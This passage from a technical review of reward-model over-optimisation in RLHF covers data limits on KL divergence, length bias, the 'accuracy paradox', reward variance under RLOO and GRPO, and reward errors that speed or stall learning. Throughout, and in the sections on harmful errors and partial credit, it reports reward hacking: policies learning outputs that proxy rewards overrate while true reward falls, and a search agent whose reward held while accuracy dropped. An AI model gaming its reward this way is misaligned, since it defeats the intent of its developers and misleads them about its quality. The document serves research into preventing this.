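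2. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are eligible. The policy knows nothing about the rest, so it can expect only the average reward from them. At best, it finds the top answer among those $2pM$, and the expected advantage of the best of that many normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons from which a policy can achieve a gain within a constant factor of this upper bound, so the gain can grow as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$.

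Extra labels raise the data limit slowly because it depends on the logarithm of their number. If every answer is eligible, the limit is about 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, an increase of only 37% for 500 times as many labels.

This also means that the divergence $K$ should grow only as $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Up to roughly $\log M$, more divergence can increase the true reward, but beyond that the comparisons contain no further information about which answers are better. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies at most about 0.7 nats of extra divergence, which for best-of-n means at most twice as many draws. A team with a tenth of the labels should plan on up to 2.3 nats less divergence.

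The theorem predicts that the true reward stops rising once divergence passes the data limit, but it does not predict a drop. The true reward drops only if the proxy confidently scores bad answers above good ones, which real networks do.

The formula fit the results well in experiments with the 70-billion-parameter gold model and three sizes of proxy. For each proxy, the researchers drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score at any number of draws. They also reweighted the same answers, as an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and method, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain. For the smallest proxy with clean labels and best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$.

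Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% in that case, and it explained slightly more than $\sqrt{\log M}$ did when about a third of the smallest proxy's labels were wrong. With ten data points per fit, the two are hard to tell apart. The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is much stronger than that for the exact square root.

The experiments also have some limitations. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset 300 comparisons at a time by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered just two prompts. Part of the benefit may therefore come from greater variety rather than from more labels. They fitted the height of the peak, but the rule for choosing $K$ rests on the theory. They also did not train a policy by reinforcement learning, so the optimiser could only choose among answers that the starting model had already written.

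Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, allow for quality to fall as the number of draws, $n$, grows. They measure a reward model's weakness by $\varepsilon$, its typical error in score on the starting policy's outputs. Their bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good policy has the form $A/n+\varepsilon\sqrt n$, up to constants. The first term shrinks because more draws are likelier to include a good answer, and the second grows because more draws make the reward model likelier to pick an answer it has overrated. If $A is treated as fixed, the bound is lowest when $n$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$. Doubling the error therefore cuts the best number of draws by 37% and raises the bound's lowest value by 59%.

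These guarantees are for the worst case, and they are too pessimistic for some reward models. For example, adding a constant to every score would increase $\varepsilon$ without changing any choice. But Huang and colleagues also prove that, for any selection method, there are cases in which the shortfall is at least proportional to $\varepsilon$.

### Small models lean on length

If unfamiliar outputs cause the fall, weak reward models may misjudge them by relying on simple features. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy instead has an implicit reward, proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between an output's current probability and its probability before training.

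Researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries. As they loosened the KL constraint, the models' win rates rose and then fell. The smallest model drifted furthest from its starting point under the same settings and began to get worse almost immediately. Under one of the three training methods, the largest model hardly over-optimised at all.

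Rafailov and colleagues then checked how much of the implicit reward they could predict from a summary's length alone. Length explained much more of it in the smallest model than in the other two. This fits Gao and colleagues' suggestion that a reward model learns to favour longer text and does so too strongly. But correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation, so length was not the only cause.

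Because the reward model and the policy are the same network, a smaller reward model always comes with a smaller policy, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Among models of the same size, better ranking accuracy did not lead to better summaries.

With few labels, a policy can minimise the training loss while producing outputs that nobody has judged. Suppose there are three possible outputs and only two comparisons, one preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ and the other preferring $y_2$ to $y_1$. The training loss is lowest when $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the time achieves this, but so does one that always gives $y_3$, which appears in neither comparison. More comparisons would rule out some of these policies, but a dataset can cover only a tiny part of the possible outputs.

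### What supplied the restraint?

A weak reward model therefore supports only light optimisation. Many of the studies where weak rewards worked well limited optimisation by other means, so it is important to check how much took place.

The usual way to limit optimisation is a KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted much like early stopping. At a given divergence it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Such a penalty can stop optimisation before the true reward starts to fall, making a bad reward model look safe without fixing it.

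This may have happened in the causal extraction study, where da Silva and colleagues used a KL penalty and skipped batches with a KL over 2. In the reinforcement learning formula with $\alpha=1$, a divergence of 2 gives a true reward of 1.22 if $\beta$ is 0.4 and 1.17 if $\beta$ is 0.5, a difference of 4%. At a divergence of 20, the true rewards are 1.79 and 1.12. These values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are invented, and the formula is unreliable very close to the starting policy. Still, the example shows how four reward models trained on different amounts of human labelling could produce equally good extractors even if some would have failed in a longer run.

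Other successes had similar protection. ChatUIE also used a KL penalty with its learned reward model, and the policies trained on BLEU made only one pass over 5,000 prompts. But having some penalty is not enough. Mahmoud and colleagues used a small coefficient of 0.01, and the policy trained with the weak checker still got worse after step 200.

A KL penalty can't explain every good result. *EAGER* set the penalty to zero, on the grounds that a model has to move well away from its original behaviour to learn the precise output format of event extraction. Its simple rewards still improved the policy. But its main reward compared each output directly with a human annotation, so it was weak only in being crude. That is quite different from a small network that estimates quality after being trained on too few labels.

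Researchers could test what the weak reward itself contributed in the causal extraction study by repeating the runs with steadily looser KL limits and having people judge samples from each. If the extractions stayed good at ten times the divergence, their quality would be attributable to the reward model rather than the KL limit. These runs might be hard to complete, because da Silva and colleagues' training was already unstable at high KL values.

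## Can a less accurate reward model train a better policy?

In most of the experiments described so far, a weaker reward model made the true reward peak earlier and lower. But in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that reward models of middling accuracy trained better policies than the most accurate ones did. Their experiment has too many weaknesses to establish this, but later work shows that a less accurate reward model can train a better policy for a while, because the policy can learn faster from it.

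### The accuracy paradox

Chen and colleagues' policies were three sizes of T5, an older family of Google language models, and they wrote long answers to ambiguous factual questions. For each of three criteria (relevance, factuality and completeness), the researchers trained reward models based on Longformer, a network designed for long texts, for anywhere from a few steps to several thousand. Accuracy on test data ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. The researchers then used PPO to train policies against these reward models and scored the results with a separate judge model for each criterion. Moderately accurate reward models produced the highest-scoring policies on every criterion and at every policy size.

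Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting. But they measured accuracy on test data, where a reward model that had overfitted its training examples should have done worse. The policies might have overfitted instead, but the paper does not compare the policies' scores on training and test questions.

The judges' accuracy is a bigger problem. They were 69.6% accurate on relevance, 77.8% on factuality and 70.9% on completeness, which is within a point of the best reward models under test. If a judge with 70% accuracy makes random mistakes on a yes-or-no criterion, they shrink a real improvement of 10 points to a measured 4. Consistent mistakes could reverse the comparison by favouring a policy whose reward model had similar biases.

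Chance could also produce much of the pattern. The paper lists a single random seed. If ten reward models were equally good at training policies, the most accurate would have a one in ten chance of coming first in any comparison. Over nine independent comparisons (three criteria for each of three policy sizes), it would have about a 39% chance of never coming first. The real comparisons shared reward models and judges, so their agreement is even weaker evidence.

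Accuracy also varied with training length, so the reward models may have differed in other ways, such as how confident their scores were. Chen and colleagues stopped any run whose KL divergence from the starting policy passed 20, so a reward model that moved the policy quickly could have had a shorter run than the others. What would have happened beyond the cut-off is unknown.

### How well does accuracy predict the result?

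Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, varied accuracy more cleanly by training ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairings. For each pairing, they divided the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the gold reward directly.

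More accurate proxies usually trained better policies. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share of the possible gain was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly. Still, proxies with similar accuracy sometimes gave quite different results.

That would not happen under the simple model from the previous section, where the proxy is the truth plus random error. In that model, accuracy determines how much of the gain survives. If $\rho$ is the true reward's variance as a share of the proxy's total variance, then

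$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\sqrt{\rho}.$$

When the error and the true reward have equal variance, accuracy is 75% and best-of-n keeps 71% of the gain it would get without error. When the error's variance is three times as large, accuracy is 67% and best-of-n keeps half. Wen and colleagues compared their best-of-n results with the curve this model predicts and found clear outliers. As the number of draws grew, the gold score hardly fell with one gold model, but with another it fell under nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor predictor of over-optimisation.

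*RewardBench 2* (2025) found the same difference between selection and training in a larger comparison. The benchmark tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 sampling results. They were much less predictive of PPO results, which were measured with 17 reward models. The lowest-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even if the reward model had a top score. These PPO results use the best checkpoint of each run, so they would not show any later decline.

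*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* points out that accuracy counts every misranked pair as equally harmful, which may be part of the reason a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy. Accuracy also doesn't measure the distance between scores, which affects how fast a policy can learn from them.

### Why a flat reward slows learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, distinguish a reward model's ranking accuracy, the share of output pairs that it puts in the right order, from its reward variance. For an input $x$, reward variance measures how widely a reward model $r$ spreads the scores of outputs drawn from the current policy:

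$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big].$$

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the gaps between them, mostly for outputs the policy is likely to produce. The same reward model can therefore have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so comparing variance between reward models requires a common scale.

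Razin and colleagues prove that the training time $t$ needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount satisfies

$$t\;\ge\;C\cdot\big(\text{average reward variance of the starting policy}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

The factor $C$ depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum output length and the network's sensitivity to changes in its parameters. The bound applies to gains in the true reward as well as the proxy. If $C$ stays the same, cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time. The theorem only sets a minimum time, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning. However, *MMR1* (2025) shows that for REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm, the expected improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance.

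The reason is easiest to see in a policy with one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each output, where a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. If $V$ is the policy's average reward, then

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big),\qquad \|\nabla V\|^2=\sum_y\pi(y)^2\big(r(y)-V\big)^2\le\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)].$$

An output contributes much to the gradient only if it is likely and its score is far from average. When the likely outputs score about the same, they contribute little because $r(y)-V$ is small. An unlikely output contributes little even if its score is excellent, because $\pi(y)$ is small. The gradient therefore vanishes as the variance approaches zero.

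Razin and colleagues show that when the variance is low, both the initial gradient and the higher derivatives are small. The gradient therefore cannot grow quickly, so the policy stays in the flat region for some time.

Suppose a policy produces outputs A, B and C with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1. The table compares training on the true reward with training on two proxies, with no KL penalty. The fourth column gives the true reward's initial rate of increase per unit of training time.

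| Scores for A, B and C | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance | Initial rise in true reward | True reward after unlimited training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.8, 1 (true reward) | 3 of 3 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 1 |
| 0, 0.01, 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.019 | 0.0013 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0.9 | 2 of 3 | 0.248 | 0.096 | 0.8 |

The first proxy ranks every pair correctly but barely separates A from B, which make up 98% of the outputs. The second proxy wrongly ranks B above C but separates A from B clearly. Training on the second proxy initially raises the true reward about 74 times as fast as training on the first, and somewhat faster than training on the true reward itself. But the second proxy eventually leads the policy to give B every time, for a true reward of 0.8, whereas the first proxy and the true reward lead it to C.

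Razin and colleagues prove a more extreme version of this. For any starting policy of this simple kind, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to raise the true reward, while training with one that misorders almost every pair of outputs can raise it quickly. The inaccurate model works because it scores a single good output far above all the rest. More generally, at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models raise the true reward quickly and others slowly, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer an inaccurate one.

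None of this applies to best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there. With 16 draws in the example above, best-of-n with the first proxy returns C about 28% of the time and otherwise almost always returns B. Its average true reward is about 0.86, compared with 0.8 for the second proxy.

### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B, with the reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five proxies on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying how many pairs came from the policy's own outputs and how many from outputs in the dataset. A sixth reward model used ArmoRM's scores but multiplied them by 0.001 for half the prompts, which kept the ranking perfect but left almost nothing to learn on those prompts.

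| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on stored outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

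The training algorithm was RLOO, which compares each output's score with those of other outputs for the same prompt. The compressed reward model raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate proxies did. During roughly the first pass over the prompts, training on one of the proxies even worked better than training on the gold reward directly. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and in some cases could fall.

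Razin and colleagues scaled each reward model's scores to have a total variance of 1 across all prompts and outputs. The gold reward's variance of 0.256 means that only about a quarter of its total variance came from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest came from differences between prompts, which RLOO can't learn from. For the proxy trained only on the policy's outputs, the share RLOO could learn from was 63%.

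After one epoch (here, half a pass over the prompts), reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward across the six reward models. Accuracy on the policy's own outputs had a correlation of −0.28 with that gain. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The artificial reward model, which had perfect accuracy and very low variance, has a large influence on the negative figure because there are only six data points. The figure therefore does not mean that accuracy was harmful. Variance and accuracy on the policy's outputs rank the other five reward models in exactly the same order, so the experiment can't show which of the two properties made the better proxies work. In three similar sets of runs with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the correlation between variance and the gain in gold reward was only 0.26 to 0.41.

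The table also suggests that a reward model that seems less accurate can work well because accuracy depends on which outputs are tested. Of the five proxies, the one with the lowest accuracy on stored outputs had the highest accuracy on the policy's own outputs. A developer who tested only on stored outputs would rank the proxies almost backwards. According to Razin and colleagues, reward models that were accurate on stored outputs but not on the policy's own were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

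Reward variance might explain some of the results in *The Accuracy Paradox*. The reward model that trained the best policy gave more varied rewards than the most accurate one for relevance, but less varied rewards for factuality. Chen and colleagues also report how rewards varied over a training run rather than among answers to the same question.

### What changes with GRPO

GRPO rescales rewards before using them. If the outputs sampled for one input have scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$, the weight of output $i$ in the update is

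$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

Multiplying all the scores for an input by 0.001 leaves these weights unchanged. In the example with outputs A, B and C, about 85% of groups of eight contain no C. In those groups, the first proxy gives only scores of 0 and 0.01, but GRPO assigns the same weights as it would for scores of 0 and 1. So GRPO should remove much of the disadvantage of a compressed reward.

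Razin and colleagues did not run the compressed reward model with GRPO, which would have tested this directly. Instead, they used GRPO to repeat a second experiment, which used four publicly available reward models to train three policies of about 1 billion parameters each. The table gives the results for Pythia-1B, averaged over three runs.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in gold reward |
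|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.405 | 70.0% | 0.296 | 0.131 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.528 | 70.0% | 0.229 | 0.067 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.544 | 70.5% | 0.430 | 0.101 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.549 | 63.9% | 0.477 | 0.080 |

The reward model with the lowest variance produced the largest gain in gold reward. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and the lowest accuracy for all three policies. It always produced the largest gain in proxy reward but never the largest in gold reward. For a Llama policy fine-tuned on the same dataset, the four gold gains ranged from 0.274 to 0.290, too close to separate. For an instruction-tuned Llama policy, the most accurate reward model did best, with a gain of 0.159.

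So these runs don't show that a less accurate reward model is better under GRPO, and they offer little support for choosing a reward model by variance alone. They do support another of Razin and colleagues' conclusions, that the best reward model depends on the policy.

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, tried to raise the reward variance without changing the ranking. For each group of eight outputs, they replaced the scores with ones that had the largest possible variance while keeping the same order and probability-weighted average. The new scores take at most three values: the maximum, the minimum and one in between. Averaged over four runs, Pythia policies trained this way for one pass through the prompts gained gold reward faster than policies trained with ordinary GRPO.

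This is better evidence that the spacing of scores matters, because the ranking stayed the same. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a larger spread alone can't explain the improvement. It must come from the new pattern of gaps between scores, for example from treating several fairly good answers as equally good. Yang and colleagues measured speed and did not train long enough to test whether their method delays over-optimisation.

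### Faster learning is not protection

High variance helps a policy improve more over a given stretch of training. That can be valuable when computing time is limited, and most training on human preferences lasts only a few passes over the data. But the same gradient that moves the policy towards better outputs also moves it towards outputs that the reward model overrates. For example, under GRPO, RM-Gemma-2B raised the proxy reward of the fine-tuned Llama policy by 1.03, about twice as much as either GRM model did, while the gold reward rose by about the same amount with all three.

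Accuracy looks more useful if the limit is on divergence instead of time. Razin and colleagues found that accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. In their Pythia-2.8B runs, the perfectly accurate but compressed reward model was slow, though it reached the same gold reward as the inaccurate proxies with much less divergence. A developer with enough computing time could train longer with it, whereas training longer with an inaccurate proxy would eventually take the policy past the peak in the true reward.

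A very flat reward would slow the policy's exploitation of the reward model's mistakes. But it would also slow real improvement, because the time bound applies to any reward function, including the true one. The effect would be much like lowering the learning rate or stopping early.

Learning speed could also have affected the comparison between reward models in the causal extraction study. Reinforcement learning lasted only one pass through the data, so a reward model with wider gaps between its scores might have had an advantage, but da Silva and colleagues did not report reward variance.

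Accuracy and variance both change during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates this with a toy problem in which a policy chooses points on a plane and a tiny network serves as the reward model. The network ranked points accurately in the region where the starting policy usually chose them. As training moved the policy's choices elsewhere, accuracy fell quickly, and the true reward rose and then fell. High initial accuracy and variance can therefore predict good early progress, but not when the true reward will start to fall.

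## Why can some reward errors help?

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang and colleagues (2026) prove that some reward errors do no harm and that one kind can speed up learning. A policy can put so much probability on a decent answer that training stalls before it reaches a better one. A reward model that wrongly scores the decent answer as bad prevents this.

### How a middling answer traps the policy

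The simple policy from the previous section has one adjustable number $\theta_y$ (a logit) for each output. Exact gradient training changes each logit at the rate $\pi(y)\,A(y)$, where the advantage $A(y)=r(y)-V$ is the output's reward minus the policy's current average reward. An output's logit therefore rises quickly only if the output is both better than average and already fairly likely.

Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1, a middling one has 0.8, and everything else has −1. The policy starts by giving these probabilities of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.899. The table compares training on the true reward with training on a proxy that wrongly gives the middling output a reward of −1. For simplicity, it treats everything else as a single output.

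| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Logit growth, true reward | Proxy reward | Logit growth, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0018 | 1 | 0.0020 |
| Middling | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1618 | −1 | −0.0002 |
| Everything else | 0.899 | −1 | −0.1636 | −1 | −0.0018 |

The average true reward is about −0.82, so the best and middling outputs have similar advantages of 1.82 and 1.62. But the middling output is 100 times as likely, so its logit at first grows about 89 times as fast.

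After about 7 units of training time, the policy gives the middling answer 90% of the time. The average reward then approaches 0.8, so the best output's advantage is only about 0.2, and this is multiplied by the output's tiny probability. That probability eventually falls to roughly one in 100,000, and the policy takes about 650,000 units of time to move away from the middling answer.

With the proxy, only the best output has an above-average reward from the start, so no other output competes with it. After about 300 time units, the policy produces it 90% of the time. Halving its starting probability would roughly double the time needed with the proxy but quadruple the time needed with the true reward.

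Reward variance doesn't explain the difference, because the true reward's initial variance is about 74 times the proxy's. The true reward's variance falls sharply later, when the policy produces the middling output nearly every time.

### What the theorem proves

Shang and colleagues' theorem covers a single prompt and a linear softmax policy, in which each output has a fixed list of numbers (its features) and its logit is a weighted sum of them. The features are orthonormal, so raising one output's logit doesn't change the others. Training follows exact gradients in infinitely small steps, so random sampling doesn't affect the result.

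Let $p$ be the best output's starting probability. Training on the true reward takes at least $c\,p^{-14/13}$ time to get within a chosen margin of the maximum true reward, while training on the proxy takes at most $C\,p^{-1}$ when the proxy gives the middling output the lowest score. The constants $c$ and $C$ depend on the rewards and the margin. As $p$ shrinks, the gap between the two times grows without bound.

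The two exponents are close, so the gap is guaranteed only when $p$ is extremely small. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 and a margin of 0.1, the constants in the full theorem give a crossover at a $p$ of about $10^{-78}$. That is roughly the probability of one particular 260-token answer if each token has a probability of one half. The theorem also requires the combined initial probability of the bad outputs to be between 4% and 8%, so it doesn't apply to the example above.

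The trap appears under much milder conditions. Shang and colleagues simulated five outputs with the same three reward levels, starting the middling output at a probability of 0.5 and the best at 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15. The policy stalled on the middling output in all three cases, and for longer when the best output started lower. When the proxy instead scored the middling output −1, the policy went straight to the best one. Training on sampled outputs instead of exact gradients gave similar results.

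The assumption about features matters more for language models, where an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probability of similar answers. If the best and middling outputs have opposing features, the policy has more trouble moving from the middling output to the best one, and may never get there. If their features are similar enough, learning the middling output helps the policy learn the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that in this second case, scoring the middling output low can keep the policy from ever getting close to the maximum reward.

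In the causal extraction example, "the new factory opened" is a middling answer and "the new factory opened late" is the best. They differ by one word, so a policy that learns to write the first has probably learned most of what it needs to write the second. Giving the shorter answer a low score might well do harm, although the theorem does not directly apply to real networks.

### A flaw in the learning rule

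*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) had already described the trap. In its simulation, which began with a deliberately bad policy, training stayed near an inferior choice for about 8 million steps. Shang and colleagues show that the delay has no upper limit and that a reward error can remove it.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain why the middling output keeps gaining probability. Bad outputs pull the average reward below the middling output's reward, so the middling output still has a positive advantage even when the policy produces it almost every time. In the example above, once the middling output dominates, the best output's logit grows faster than the middling output's only if the best output is at least 4.5 times as likely as all the bad ones together.

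The proposed remedy keeps the reward unchanged but weights each output's contribution to the update according to its advantage and how improbable it is. Rare outputs with negative advantages then have almost no influence, so they no longer help keep the middling output's probability high. In an example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, ordinary training took more than 7,000 steps to move away from the middling output, while training with the modified rule did so much faster.

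Mei and Osband also give a counterexample in which the method fails because different inputs share parameters, as they do in any neural network. In their test with a small network on images of handwritten digits, the method still recovered faster than ordinary training. If a better learning rule can remove the trap, the helpful reward error only compensates for a weakness in training and has no value of its own. Best-of-n doesn't have this weakness. With 16 draws in the example, selecting by the true reward gives an average true reward of about 0.48, while selecting by the proxy gives −0.79, because the proxy doesn't distinguish the middling output from the bad ones.

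### Benign, beneficial and harmful errors

Shang and colleagues sort reward errors by what they do to the policy's probabilities.

| Category | The error | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | An inferior output gets too high a score, but one still below the policy's current average | The output attracts no probability |
| Benign | The policy almost never produces the wrongly scored output | Training hardly changes for a limited time |
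| Beneficial | A middling output, much likelier than the best one, gets a low score | The policy avoids the trap |
| Harmful | A bad output scores above the best one | The policy can learn to produce it, which is reward hacking |
| Harmful | A bad output, likelier than the best one, scores above average but below the best | The policy stalls on the bad output |

The last category is the opposite of the beneficial error. No bad output gets the highest score, so a developer looking for exploitable errors might miss this kind, but the policy can still spend most of a training run producing a bad output.

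An error that overrates outputs the policy rarely produces may still do harm if training runs long enough. In the proof, such an error counts as harmless only if the policy's starting probability of producing those outputs is below a threshold, which shrinks exponentially with the length of training. For example, if the reward model overrates causes that begin with "due to" and the policy almost never writes them, the error may have no visible effect in a short run but ruin a much longer one.

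The same error can also change category as the policy changes. An output with a score of 0.3 gains probability if the policy's average score is 0 and loses it if the average is 0.5. Even a complete list of a reward model's mistakes is therefore not enough to determine whether the model is safe to train on.

### Does harm-aware accuracy predict better?

Shang and colleagues adjust ranking accuracy to reflect these categories. Their harm-aware accuracy counts a pair as correct if the worse output scores below either the better output or the policy's average score for that prompt. Suppose the average is 0.5 and the reward model gives the better output 0.2 and the worse one 0.3. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because neither output would gain probability.

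That leniency can hide a serious problem. When a reward model gives the better of two outputs a low score, the error may be harmless or even useful if that output is only middling. But if it is the best answer available, the error trains the policy to avoid it. The measure doesn't penalise either error, because a pair of outputs doesn't show whether a better one exists.

To test the measure, the researchers trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 public reward models. They repeated each combination three times and used ArmoRM as the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher correlation with the gain in gold reward than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation stayed below 0.4 for every policy, and some correlations in the study were negative.

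For each measure, the table shows what share of the best gain among the 13 reward models a developer would lose by picking the model that scores highest on that measure. These figures are calculated from the gains and accuracies that Shang and colleagues report.

| Policy | Loss when picking by ordinary accuracy | Loss when picking by harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26% | 0% |
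| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy does better for the two Llama policies, selecting the same reward model for both, and slightly worse for OLMo. For Qwen, the two measures differ by at most 0.4 percentage points for any reward model. These results are weak evidence for preferring the new measure, although the theory gives a reason to expect it to help.

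Of the 13 reward models, internlm2-1_8b-reward produced the largest gain when training OLMo, but it made the smaller Llama policy much worse. A GPT judge preferred the trained Llama policy's answers to the original model's only 0.9% of the time. The reward model's ordinary accuracy was 82.8% in both cases, and its harm-aware accuracy was nearly the same (85.4% for OLMo and 85.0% for Llama), so neither measure predicted the failure.

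The least accurate of the 13 reward models in the same experiment, RM-Gemma-2B, did surprisingly well. Its accuracy was 77.8%, but it produced the second-largest gain for the larger Llama policy and for OLMo, and the third-largest for the smaller Llama. For Qwen it ranked second to last. Forgiving harmless errors raised its accuracy for the larger Llama policy to 87.8%, which fits the idea that many of its mistakes there didn't matter but doesn't show that any of them helped.

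Shang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to outputs that the policy was unlikely to produce. This didn't consistently improve the predictions, so errors on rare outputs were probably not the main reason accuracy predicted so little. Measuring accuracy on prompts from RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts made the predictions much worse.

### When partial credit teaches only the easy half

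A similar trap occurs in practice when a task has several requirements. A developer can give partial credit for meeting some of them, or reward an answer only when it meets them all. Shang and colleagues compared the two by adding a pair of instructions to ordinary prompts and training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. Partial credit gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the all-or-nothing reward gave 1 for following both.

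In one pair of instructions, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. The first instruction is far easier, and with partial credit the policy learned only that one, whereas it could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. The other pair asked for exactly 13 numbers and for each word to be on its own line. The policy started out about equally likely to follow either instruction, and both rewards worked well.

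Whether partial credit counts as a reward error depends on what a half-right answer is worth, even though the training is identical either way. If only a fully correct answer has value, partial credit is a harmful error because it gives a failed answer a middling score. If a half-right answer has some value, partial credit is accurate and the all-or-nothing reward is the beneficial error.

However, the cruder reward was unreliable. With the verb and alphabet pair, the policy learned both instructions in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. This is probably because a reward for full success provides no signal until the policy succeeds by chance. Each training step used 96 answers to each of 16 prompts, so if one answer in 10,000 followed both instructions, only about one step in seven would include a success.

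A difference in starting difficulty didn't always cause trouble either. With two other unequal pairs, partial credit taught both instructions at a similar pace, and the all-or-nothing reward failed with one of these pairs. The researchers tried several pairs for each policy and reported those they considered representative, so the experiment shows that the trap can occur in a language model but not how often.

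The case for partial credit is strongest when full success is very rare. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) rewards the fraction of a checklist that a response satisfies, because a strict pass-or-fail reward would give zero to two responses of quite different quality. It acknowledges that this can reward incomplete responses. *Beyond Binary* (2026) finds that adding up the tests a program passes biases training, and proposes weighting the tests to account for difficulty. The reward can also change during training. Shang and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues in which starting with partial credit and then switching to all-or-nothing rewards worked better than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

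Partial credit can also lead a policy to game the reward. *What Broke & Why*, which describes the search agent whose reward held steady while its exact-match accuracy fell, recommends a graded reward only if every increase requires getting closer to a correct answer. The verb instruction meets that condition, but the policy still got stuck. So a reward can have no obvious loopholes and still lead to a poor result.

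### What this means for choosing a weak reward

An error helps in the way the theorem describes only if several conditions hold at once. The policy must be much more likely to produce a middling answer than the best one, but still able to find the best one. The two answers must not be too similar. The reward model must underrate the middling answer but score the best one correctly.

A small or poorly trained reward model is unlikely to make errors in this pattern. It has usually learned from common outputs, so it should judge a familiar middling answer fairly well and make more mistakes on a rare excellent one, which is the reverse of the helpful pattern. Random errors would sometimes help, but they would also distort the best answer's score or raise a bad answer above it.

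Even a well-placed error is harmful if training stops early. After 100 units of time in the worked example, a policy trained on the true reward averages about 0.79, while one trained on the proxy is still near −0.8. If the policy never finds the best output, training on the proxy leaves it near −0.8, which is much worse than being trapped at 0.8.

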